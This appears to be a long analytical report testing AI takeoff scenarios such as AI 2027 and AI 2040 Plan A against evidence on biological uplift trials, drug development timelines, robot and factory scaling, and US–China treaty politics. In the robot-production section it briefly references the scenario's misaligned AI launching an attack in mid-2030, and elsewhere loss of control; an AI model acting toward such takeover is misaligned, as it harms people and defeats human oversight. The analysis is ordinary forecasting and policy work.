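It is hard to run trials like this fast enough to keep up with AI. According to a researcher who helped run this one, it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way (METR, 2026). The researcher suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. The researcher also warns that a trial may understate what AI could do for someone who had learned to use it well. For example, 40% of the AI group never showed a model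 a photograph of their work. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

### How developers rate their newer models

Developers judge that their newer models could help beginners. Anthropic concludes in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

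OpenAI's "High" rating for biology is for models that could give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* records that the company has used the rating since July 2025, when it applied it to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definite evidence that the product could give such help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same rating for both models that OpenAI released in November. The non-profit SecureBio tested one of them before release, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability.

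These ratings don't contradict the trial, which tested models more than a year older. But the ratings are judgements about what a model could do, and the 2025 models had also looked impressive on paper. If the developers are right, the scenario's claim about July 2027 has partly come true early, though in top models with safeguards rather than in a cheap model. Anthropic gives the general public a version with strong biology safeguards and requires biomedical organisations to apply for a less restricted one, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

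### How long a new drug takes

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known version of the medical claim in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that powerful AI would produce 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, many diseases have cures by 2029.

Biologists and drug developers object that reasoning is only part of their work. Cells and mice need time to grow, and a trial of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks has to last long enough for some untreated patients to have one. Growth economists make the same argument about bottlenecks in the whole economy, but for drugs there are good figures for each stage, published by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010).

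| Stage | Years | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, from choosing a biological target to a finished molecule | 4.5 | 51% |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 | 69% |
| Phase I: is it safe in a few people? | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II: does it seem to work? | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III: does it work in a large trial? | 2.5 | 70% |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 | 91% |
| Total | 13.5 | 4% |

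If AI made discovery instantaneous, a new drug would take 9 years instead of 13.5, so the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast. A drug that a superintelligence designed in January 2028 would normally reach patients in 2037. The cures in *AI 2027* could exist as designs in 2029, but doctors couldn't prescribe them unless governments abandoned most of the usual testing.

AI might also shorten the later stages. Each row in the next table adds one more change to those above it.

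| Change | Years to a new drug | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | |
| Discovery takes no time | 9 | 1.5 times |
| Computer models replace animal tests | 8 | 1.7 times |
| One 2.5-year trial replaces Phases II and III | 5.5 | 2.5 times |
| Approval and launch take six months | 4.5 | 3 times |

Even the mildest version of Amodei's prediction, 50 years of progress in 10, requires a fivefold speed-up. If each new generation of drugs depends on what doctors learned from the previous one, a generation would have to take 2.7 years, and Phase III alone takes almost that long.

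### More drugs, or sooner

However, much medical progress doesn't depend on such a sequence. Companies can test a thousand drugs at once if they have enough patients, staff and money. Progress then depends on how many of the drugs work. According to Paul and colleagues' figures, only 12% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market, and Phase II has the highest failure rate. If AI doubled the success rate in that phase to 68%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new drugs. If every drug succeeded, they would produce more than eight times as many. The first would still take nine years to arrive, but many good drugs might follow.

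Better drugs would also be quicker to test. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of patients to detect any effect. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, and a company can recruit them sooner. But the disease develops just as slowly in a smaller trial. To show within a year that a drug delays dementia by five years, researchers would need an early measure, such as a blood test, that reliably predicts the outcome. AI might find one, but proving it reliable would take years of observing patients.

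Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how fast testing and approval can go. The company and its government partners settled on the design in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome, and the United States authorised the vaccine for emergency use that December. Even with close to instantaneous discovery, testing and approval took eleven months, though that is far less than nine years. Governments had paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccine worked, and companies overlapped stages that they normally run in order. The virus was also spreading so widely that a trial with 30,000 people produced a result within months. Most of those methods would work for other medicines if governments wanted them badly enough, but trials for slow diseases would not produce results as quickly.

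Finding new uses for existing drugs is another shortcut. Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?* mentions this as a possible use for two AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. A drug that doctors already prescribe could often skip discovery, animal tests and Phase I, which would leave 6.5 years of the process by Paul and colleagues' figures. Robin has identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. According to *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, both systems did in hours what usually takes a research team weeks or months. That saves at most months in a process that takes years, unless the systems also choose better drugs.

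### Choosing and testing ideas

Better choices matter in the laboratory too, because testing a bad idea takes time that could go to a better one. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. With a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so this weakness may not last. The criteria were also based on what each laboratory decided, which may not always have been the best option.

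If AI makes it much quicker to come up with ideas but not to test them, testing becomes the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest problem.

A backlog of untested ideas can grow even while science speeds up, for example if a laboratory tests twice as many ideas as before but comes up with three times as many. That laboratory would gain more from faster experiments, or from a better way of rejecting bad ideas, than from more hypotheses.

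## Logistics: robots, factories, chips and power checked against production records

In takeoff scenarios, industry speeds up even more than medicine, because no law of nature fixes how long it takes to build a factory, whereas a drug trial can't run faster than the disease it studies. Once AI can run factories and control robots in these scenarios, machines build more machines, and physical output doubles every year or faster. Parts of this prediction are easy to check because there are good records of how fast industry has grown.

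### How machines would build more machines

The process is a loop with five steps:

1. Robots mine raw materials and refine them.
2. Factories turn the materials into parts such as motors, gears, batteries and chips.
3. Other factories assemble the parts into robots, machine tools and computers.
4. New power plants and solar panels supply the electricity.
5. Robots put up the next factories and install the machines, and the loop starts again.

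Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that growth is slow today because industry can make everything it needs except workers. Suppose 100 machines can make another 100 in a year, besides replacing any that wear out. If they all keep making machines, their number doubles every year. But a country that did this now would soon have nobody to run the new machines. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace old equipment. If factories could also make workers, reinvesting far more would be profitable.

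Binder estimated the speed from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and from companion tables that list the equipment each industry owns. He calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if robots did all the work but production methods stayed as they were in 2017. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

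The first doubling would take longer because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. Forethought, a research group that interviewed him, summarises his result as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

These figures measure physical output, not GDP, so the argument that families won't keep buying more refrigerators affects whether anyone would want to reinvest so much, but not the calculation itself. Binder thinks countries and companies would have to reinvest that much to keep up with their rivals.

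### Other estimates

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's growth model in full. The model has three parts. The first predicts AI's abilities from the computing power spent on it, the second determines which tasks it can do, and the third calculates economic growth and how much people choose to invest. In the standard version, growth can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70% of them.

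The standard version also predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Epoch AI itself considers extremely unlikely, so its researchers added three optional assumptions that slow growth: AI companies capture only part of the value they create, investors don't know how much automation is possible, and workers who lose their tasks can't move to others. With all three, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive at around full automation. But GATE doesn't separately model the robots needed for manual work or the slow spread of new technology, so it is weak evidence about how fast robots could build robots.

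In *Plan A*, governments let the production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026). The US limit in 2032 is 80 million robots, 16 times the number of industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025. Companies want more, so a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. American output still grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033. The blogger expects 30–60% a year, with weaker restrictions.

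| Source | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | About a year, or less with trade | Superintelligences run the factories |
| Binder | About a year, or under two with construction delays | Robots do all the work by 2017 methods |
| *Plan A* | About 14 months | Governments limit robots and computing power |
| Bayesian Investor | 18 months to 2.6 years | Weaker limits |
| Epoch AI | Under 2.6 years | AI can do at least 50–70% of tasks |

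All of the estimates assume that AI can do most or all of the work, so they do not independently confirm one another. Their agreement shows that fast growth follows fairly easily from that assumption.

### A million robots a month

In *AI 2027*, special economic zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. We can compare that rate, 12 million a year, with production records.

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11% on the year before, according to *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. Twelve million is 20 times 600,000, which takes 4.3 doublings. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports that installations in 2024 were more than twice those of ten years earlier, so the last doubling took a little less than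 ten years.

In the scenario, nothing speeds up robot production much until superintelligence arrives in December 2027. If installations kept growing by 11% a year until then, they would reach a rate of about 780,000 a year. Reaching 12 million within the next twelve months would take just under four doublings, or about one every three months. If the growth started only when the zones appear, around the middle of 2028, output would have to double every six or seven weeks.

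*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects some of the fastest industrial expansions on record. The table applies the growth rates of those expansions to robot production, starting from 780,000 a year at the end of 2027.

| Expansion | Yearly growth in output | Doubling time | Robots reach a million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in 2025 | 1.11 times | 6.6 years | 2054 |
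| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91 times | 13 months | Early 2032 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8 times | 8 months | Summer 2030 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 4.47 times | 5.6 months | Late 2029 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65 times | 5.4 months | Late 2029 |
| *AI 2027* | 15 times | 3 months | End of 2028 |

The scenario therefore needs output to double almost twice as fast as in the fastest wartime case. The AI Futures Project supposes that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times as fast as people did in the 1940s, so its figures are at least consistent with each other. At the pace of American tank production, the zones would reach their target less than a year late. The AI in the race ending doesn't attack until mid-2030, so that delay might not change the outcome, but a delay until 2032 would at least postpone the attack.

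The wartime industries started with some advantages. The United States had a huge car industry to convert and millions of unemployed people to hire, and the government could order companies to change what they made. Tank production was already growing by a factor of 2.57 a year before the expansion. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, which makes a high growth rate easier, and still took four years to become a full industry. Production has grown more slowly under recent governments, which haven't taken over whole economies. For example, American and European production of artillery shells grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year after Russia invaded Ukraine.

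### Which robots count?

*AI 2027* describes factories making "a variety of robots" but doesn't define "robot". If robot vacuum cleaners count, global production passed a million a month some time ago. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones.

Production of humanoids, the robots that could most easily take over a human workstation, is much further from the target. Factories made about 16,000 in 2025. Denain and Rivière use an illustrative figure of 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. From that level, output would have to double every two months to reach the scenario's figure on time.

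They also estimate how many humanoids could be built if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, with ordinary human managers and workers running the factories. They consider a rate of 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5–10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. The figure in *AI 2027* is a little above their plausible range and is reached two years earlier. Bank of America forecasts that shipments will rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, a tenth of the rate in *AI 2027* (Fortune, 2026).

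A simple extrapolation makes the scenario look more plausible. Humanoid robot production has been doubling every six months. If that continued, it would pass a million a month in the spring of 2030, even without superintelligence. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it started from a few hundred robots and most buyers want them for research or publicity.

By the same evidence, *Plan A* looks less extreme than *AI 2027*. If humanoid production reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then grew as fast as wartime fighter production, the world would make about 66 million humanoids in the next two years. That is fewer than the 80 million robots *Plan A* allows the United States alone in 2032, but other kinds of robots could make up the difference.

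### Floor space and gears

Denain and Rivière use the planned output of RoboFab, Agility Robotics' humanoid robot factory, to calculate that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making 12 million a year would take about 130 million square feet of factory space.

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a Chinese factory with unlimited funding, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. If the zones open in mid-2028 and must meet their target by December, nearly every plant has to match the shortest of these times and then reach full output immediately. A better manager could shorten these times by avoiding mistakes and waiting.

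The supply of parts also limits production. A reducer is a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, and a humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. If robot makers bought the world's entire supply of the scarcest types of reducer, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, so the scenario needs a 24-fold increase. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is possible by 2030 if demand soars, because gear makers don't need the clean rooms or nanometre precision of a chip plant, but the scenario allows about a year. Torque sensors would run out at 1.25 million humanoids and servo motors at about 4.5 million. Cameras wouldn't limit production, since the world makes seven billion a year.

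Clever design could avoid some of these shortages. Robots with simple grippers have already done precise work, and a warehouse robot doesn't need fingers. But dexterous hands like those Tesla is developing could triple the number of reducers per robot. Neither *AI 2027* nor Binder's article addresses whether a good general-purpose robot could do without precision gears, a question a mechanical engineer could answer.

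### Power and raw materials

The robots would not use much electricity. If each drew 500 watts on average, 12 million would draw six gigawatts, less than half a percent of the American generating capacity given in the AI Futures Project's scenario. The mines, smelters, chip plants and data centres behind them would use far more. At first, a small robot industry could outbid other customers for power. Once it was as large as the rest of the economy, it would have to wait for new power plants, so Binder's four-year doubling time for electricity is more likely to delay the later doublings than the first million robots.

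A new factory can also stand idle for lack of a transformer or a grid connection. Binder's estimate of the build-out could easily miss such a delay because it divides the economy into only 71 sectors. In the government's tables at that level, transformers share a category with household appliances, so a model built on them can't distinguish a shortage of transformers from a shortage of refrigerators. His main calculation uses finer categories, but it estimates a long-run growth rate, not how long the first factories would be delayed.

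On minerals, Binder points out that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would hardly slow growth. He expects only oil to run truly short. This is a good answer to the worry that the world has too little metal, although his main estimate leaves out the rising cost of extraction as the best deposits are used up. It is a weaker answer to the question of how soon a new mine could open, because an input that makes up a small share of costs can still cause a long delay.

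### Chips and memory

Memory chips are an example of how a sudden rise in demand from AI companies can affect other products. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) gives forecasts from the market researcher IDC. Supply agreements and AI orders already account for about half of the available capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, and shipments of phones and computers to fall by about 14% that year and again in 2027.

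This matches Binder's prediction that a robot boom will raise the price of goods at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machines and materials. It gives less support to the view that high prices will bring new supply within months.

Despite the shortage, there could be enough memory for the robots in *AI 2027*. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million copies of a leading AI model at once, or billions of copies of a more efficient one. Even the lowest figure would cover almost three years of production at a million robots a month, if each robot needed its own copy and nothing else used the memory. In practice, robots would have to compete for memory with every other use of AI.

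### Permits and skilled trades

In *AI 2027*, both governments waive the rules in the special economic zones. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it, because a state or country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than one that didn't. That argument is strongest over decades, but a two- or three-year delay in getting permits would be enough to make the scenario's dates wrong. American voters have recently been rejecting data centres in local ballots.

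The zones also need human workers at first. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories for 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 construction workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run. Those are small numbers for a large country, and most of the jobs don't require advanced skills. In *AI 2027*, the AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to guide workers step by step, which might let beginners do part of a skilled trade.

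Binder thinks that leaving a few jobs to people would not slow growth much either. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, everyone who had lost another job could move to that task, and production could grow twenty-fold before labour ran short. Binder is replying directly to economists who think weak links limit growth. But the argument assumes that the displaced workers can do the remaining tasks. If those were high-voltage wiring and repairing chip-making machines, former lawyers and van drivers would need years of training.

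### Scarce labour and weak incentives

Binder argues more broadly that past growth was slow because workers were scarce and there was little reason to build factories without them. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Western companies currently spend $90,000–100,000 on each humanoid, according to Fortune. A robot at that price would still pay for itself in four to five months if it could do the same work. Denain and Rivière agree that demand for capable robots could be far larger than the wartime demand for tanks.

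Several economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey doubted growth this fast, pointing out that no developed economy had ever sustained 10% or more a year. This lack of precedent is weak evidence against Binder, since no economy has ever been able to manufacture its workers. The practical obstacles that economists listed, such as slow construction, are stronger evidence, because plentiful labour would not remove all of them.

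Large incentives don't always lead to large investments. In GATE, the best level of investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. Even with two of the brakes applied, it was still about 15%. Investors actually spent far less, and humanoid robot companies raised only $4.3 billion that year. Epoch AI suggests that investors may have feared regulation or taxes, or doubted how cheaply AI could automate physical work, but it can't identify the main reason. If robots clearly began to replace workers, much of the doubt would disappear, and investment might rise very quickly.

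### What robots could do by late 2026

All of these calculations begin with robots that can do human work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

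A 96% success rate is impressive for a humanoid but low for a production line. If it applied to each part, a robot that handled two parts a minute would fail about five times an hour. A job of twenty steps, each with a 96% chance of success, would finish without a mistake only 44% of the time. Robots that notice their mistakes and try again would do better. The simulated test may matter more for the loop, because a robot that builds factories will face many jobs it wasn't specially trained for.

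An objection by Séb Krier, who works at an AI lab, also centers on the gap between doing a task and replacing a worker. Krier thinks the economic model behind *Plan A* moves "far too quickly" from AI that can do tasks to robots that are reliable, legal to use and well integrated into companies, and then to machines that reproduce themselves. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that its authors have argued for fast growth at length and that Krier didn't engage with their reasons. One of them adds in the comments that fast growth follows easily from full automation of the robot and chip supply chains, so Krier probably doubts that AI will ever be capable enough.

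This reply deals with only part of the objection. Robot reliability is a question about capability, but the impact inference depends on whether companies are allowed to use robots and how soon they can reorganise around them. Binder thinks a few years' delay in adoption matters little when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a claim about the long run, but a delay of that length matters in a scenario that dates every step.

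### Few logistics specialists have looked

No panel of logistics, manufacturing or power-grid specialists seems to have published a review of either AI Futures Project scenario. The closest is Denain and Rivière's report, which Epoch AI published a year after *AI 2027*. It leaves out superintelligent management and has little on robots that build robots, so it is a better test of the scenario's starting point than of its later growth.

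In the technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder thanks five people for comments or earlier work, including Tom Davidson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, but mentions no logistics specialists. In May 2026, Binder revised the series' assumptions about robots and computing to make them more realistic, which moderately lowered the growth rates.

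## Politics: published objections, the authors' replies and what governments have done

Few logistics specialists have reviewed the AI Futures Project's scenarios, but *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, drew plenty of comment on its politics. Critics argued that neither the US nor China would accept the plan's central deal, that the deal would lock in an imbalance between them, and that the US government would seize the AI companies instead. They also argued that voters would refuse to host foreign data centres and that governments would abuse the controls. Most of these critics work in technology or write about it. Specialists in arms control and US–China relations have also produced work relevant to the plan, but they were mostly writing about AI agreements in general.

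### The authors' own odds

The authors don't expect their plan to happen. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the newsletter writer Dave Friedman reports that individual authors give it a 3–15% chance. He also reports that they estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The summary of *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo from late July, gives odds of 5–20% for "Plan A (or something like it)". The looser wording may explain the higher range.

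Friedman's figures imply a chance of about 2–8% that the deal both happens and survives its first decade in good shape. If the risk of failure were the same every year, a 48% risk over ten years would mean roughly 6% a year. The deal would then have about an even chance of lasting from 2029, when it starts in the scenario, to 2040, and a 14% chance of lasting thirty years. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* cites the START nuclear treaties, which fell apart after thirty years, as a reason not to rely on a permanent halt. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, but he recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

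### Objections to a forecast and to a recommendation

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that everything in the scenario is a prediction except its main recommendations. The rest describes what the authors think would happen if governments followed the recommendations. The plan assumes good choices only from the US. The objection that America would never do it therefore counts against the recommendation only if a failed attempt would do harm, or if campaigners could achieve more by asking for something smaller. The objection that China would never do it is more damaging, because the plan doesn't assume China will choose well.

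| Objection | Who made it | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Washington wouldn't accept the deal | Friedman, newsletter writer | Mainly the forecast |
| Beijing wouldn't accept it | Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind; the online commentators Yishan and Prakash | Both |
| Washington would seize the AI companies | An unnamed reader of the announcement | Mainly the forecast |
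| Voters would refuse foreign data centres | Kyle Corbitt, AI entrepreneur | Both |
| Governments would abuse the controls | Krier; Ramez Naam, technologist and novelist | The recommendation |

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell the authors' hopes from their predictions. The authors accept this. In the scenario, for instance, Americans receive a larger dividend than foreigners. Kokotajlo says he would like the payments to be equal in the long run but expects governments to favour their own citizens.

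Some objections apply to the forecast but not to the advice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the authors are too optimistic about economic growth, but he agrees with another commentator, Shakeel Hashim, that slower growth would hardly change the authors' recommendations.

### Would both governments sign?

Friedman argues that the deal can't satisfy both sides. The authors try to attract Beijing by offering it American algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. Washington would find those concessions the hardest to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Yishan thinks China might accept equality but not a deal that enshrines American superiority, and Prakash adds that the US will insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz writes that if they are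 right, there is probably no deal both governments would accept.

Kokotajlo replies that the US would keep its lead in computing power throughout, and that China is probably getting the algorithms already because security at the AI companies is poor. He concedes that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and think time is on their side, and that they won't want a deal while they believe both. He expects one of those beliefs to change. They may see enough incidents to start worrying, or realise they won't catch up.

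An invented example shows how either change could make a deal possible. Suppose influence over the future is worth 100 points, and both governments think a race has a 30% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves them with nothing. Washington thinks it has an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and Beijing puts its own chance at 50%. Washington then expects 56 points from racing (70% of 80) and Beijing expects 35 (70% of 50). A deal with a 15% risk of catastrophe leaves an expected 85 points to share, which is less than the 91 they expect in total from racing.

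| Beliefs | Washington needs | Beijing needs | Left over from 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 56 | 35 | −6 |
| Both think a race has a 50% chance of catastrophe | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| Beijing puts its chance of winning at 20% | 56 | 14 | 15 |

So shared fear can make a bargain possible even between rivals who care only about relative power. Friedman's better argument is that Chinese leaders could understand the dangers and still refuse. They might prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI with foreign inspectors and limits on the Party. In the example, if Beijing lost more than 20 points by opening its laboratories, no deal would be possible in any row. China specialists would have to judge how much the Party would give up to avoid such inspections, and Mowshowitz agrees that the debate needs more Chinese perspectives.

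The specialists are no more hopeful about a grand bargain. In May 2026, two months before Plan A appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy think tank, said a bargain to end US–China competition in AI was "neither realistic nor desirable". But it recommended narrow talks on the most extreme risks, because China has begun to invest more in safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has run its own tests for such risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

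In a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say they think China would gladly sign an AI treaty because it expects the US to obey the rules while China cheats. Other critics expect China to refuse, so evidence that it was keen on a deal would reassure some of the plan's opponents and alarm others.

### Who should move first

Ngo doubts that rivalry with China will drive AI policy and expects domestic issues to matter more. This criticism has changed Kokotajlo's mind about one important step in the scenario. He now calls the scenario "too DC-brained" because it assumes that Washington can't regulate AI until Beijing does the same. He would rewrite it so that the US regulates its own companies first and then asks China to match it.

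He thinks this would be more realistic and a better strategy. Beijing would have more reason to take American proposals seriously if the US had already made sacrifices at home. It would also save time, which matters because Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and the deal in the scenario doesn't start until 2029. He suggests starting by requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and training, which may now take about half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%.

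Whether slowing American companies would help China depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese companies copy so much that slowing American ones is the best way to slow them. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China gains whenever others slow down, because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips. Someone who knows how Chinese laboratories work could help settle this without taking a view on superintelligence.

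### Secret projects and foreign data centres

Kokotajlo responds to the fear of cheating on the deal by arguing that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which governments can find and inspect. A secret project would have only the rest. If such a project could reach superintelligence in two years, he argues, the big companies could do it within months today, so anyone who fears the secret project should fear the present race even more. This is a good argument for preferring the deal to a race, but it doesn't show that the deal would last, and Kokotajlo accepts that a secret project could achieve a lot over decades.

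Chip smuggling could cause trouble sooner. If Beijing doesn't know where all its chips are, it can't prove that it has declared them all, even if it wants to. Kokotajlo would therefore have the United States either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

Friedman also points out that, by the project's own assessment, many of the systems needed for verification don't exist yet. Kokotajlo answers that inspectors could walk into data centres tomorrow and confirm that the chips are cold and switched off. That would be very costly because the chips would stop serving customers, but a crash programme could build the equipment for a less disruptive system in perhaps 6 to 18 months.

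In the scenario, a country that breaks the deal loses its new data centres. China builds them in Canada and the US builds them in Mongolia, so that each can seize its rival's data centres without attacking the rival's home territory. Corbitt "just can't see" Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the reason is that Canada is a soft target for the US. Kokotajlo replies that if Canada refuses, another country will want the money and the influence. But few countries would be suitable, because the host has to be a place that the US could quickly take over and China couldn't defend, and most governments would be reluctant to explain that to voters. American towns have been voting against data centres even when no foreign power is involved.

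The authors' substitute is to build chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. Kokotajlo thinks either method might be enough alone, so the plan could still work if Canada refused, provided engineers could make the kill switches secure.

Both methods depend on threats that a government might not carry out. Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 report on explosive growth, argues that China could cheat, betting that the US won't wreck its own economy by starting a round of mutual destruction. Friedman worries instead that a government might strike early in a false alarm because it expects to lose its data centres anyway. Kokotajlo says the authors made the penalty expensive on purpose, so that nobody would use it over a tariff. He accepts that a breakdown would still be very dangerous.

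### Who would control the companies?

One reader, commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement, expects the government to take over the AI companies. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and the candidates try out ever more dramatic ideas. The reader thinks the simplest idea would win, and that taking over unpopular companies is simpler than a treaty. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. The reader also cites Prohibition to show how far American politics can go, and doubts that a government afraid of superintelligence would leave it to private companies.

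Friedman expects a president to find even Plan A difficult. Companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, states influence energy and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. He thinks the authors give each country the other's strengths, so that America can suddenly command industry as China does and China becomes as open to auditors as America. These two objections point to opposite conclusions, but both concern what an alarmed president could do, which scholars of American government could judge better than AI researchers can.

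### The exchange with Séb Krier

Krier published nine objections, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers each of them. The part about robots and growth came up in the discussion of logistics.

| Krier's objection | The authors' reply |
|---|---|
| Scenarios fix their assumptions, mix prediction with advice, and seem more coherent than they are | They wish they had separated the two better, but drafting exposed contradictions that vaguer papers hide |
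| A grand plan is central planning and leaves no room for trial and error | Each country regulates its own companies, and everyone gets ten more years to experiment |
| Network taps and powers to shut down computing give states tools for repression | The president already has such powers, and the taps let the public and other countries see what he sees |
| The economics assumes that AI companies capture all the profits, and that the plan would barely reduce them | Chip makers would profit too, and the plan would cut AI companies' profits sharply |
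| These are old AI safety ideas, and muddling through works better for most risks | Companies would still find their own solutions, with more time to muddle through |
| The politics is naive about China, Taiwan, and Canada and Mongolia as hosts | The present course is terrible for China, which will realise this |
| It treats AI as a single being with drives, and alignment as something to solve once | The scenario has many AIs with different goals, and progress is fast but smooth |
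| Forcing companies to publish their algorithms destroys the incentive to invent, and banning open models isn't openness | Slower invention is intended, and training code is easier to audit than a finished model |
| Much of this work is already under way, and constant alarm is dangerous | Existing work makes the plan easier, and the plan isn't alarmist |

The authors also accused Krier of misrepresenting them, and in places they were right. He wrote that they see the lack of a world planner as a fundamental problem, but they had mentioned it as a fact the plan must work around. He also called the plan "de facto" nationalisation, although the companies stay private. However, one reader counted 16 quotations in the authors' list of misrepresentations and thought some were ordinary disagreements. A rule that makes companies publish all their research might give regulators more room to learn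 but still be too big a change to make all at once. According to Mowshowitz, Krier had said in advance that he wouldn't continue the argument.

The authors' reply on China is thin. They don't mention Taiwan, and they repeat that Beijing will come to see its own interests as they do. They concede that the tax on AI persuasion, which Krier had mocked, is weak and needs more work.

Both sides have a point about state power. A president can already take control of a company or block its exports, as the authors say. But as another reader noted, doing so uses up political support, and the president might lose in court. Having taps already installed in every data centre would make abuse easier. Publishing what they reveal would help prevent this for as long as the government kept publishing. One author accepted in the comments that if governments are bound to handle AI badly, giving them a larger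 role is "a genuine downside".

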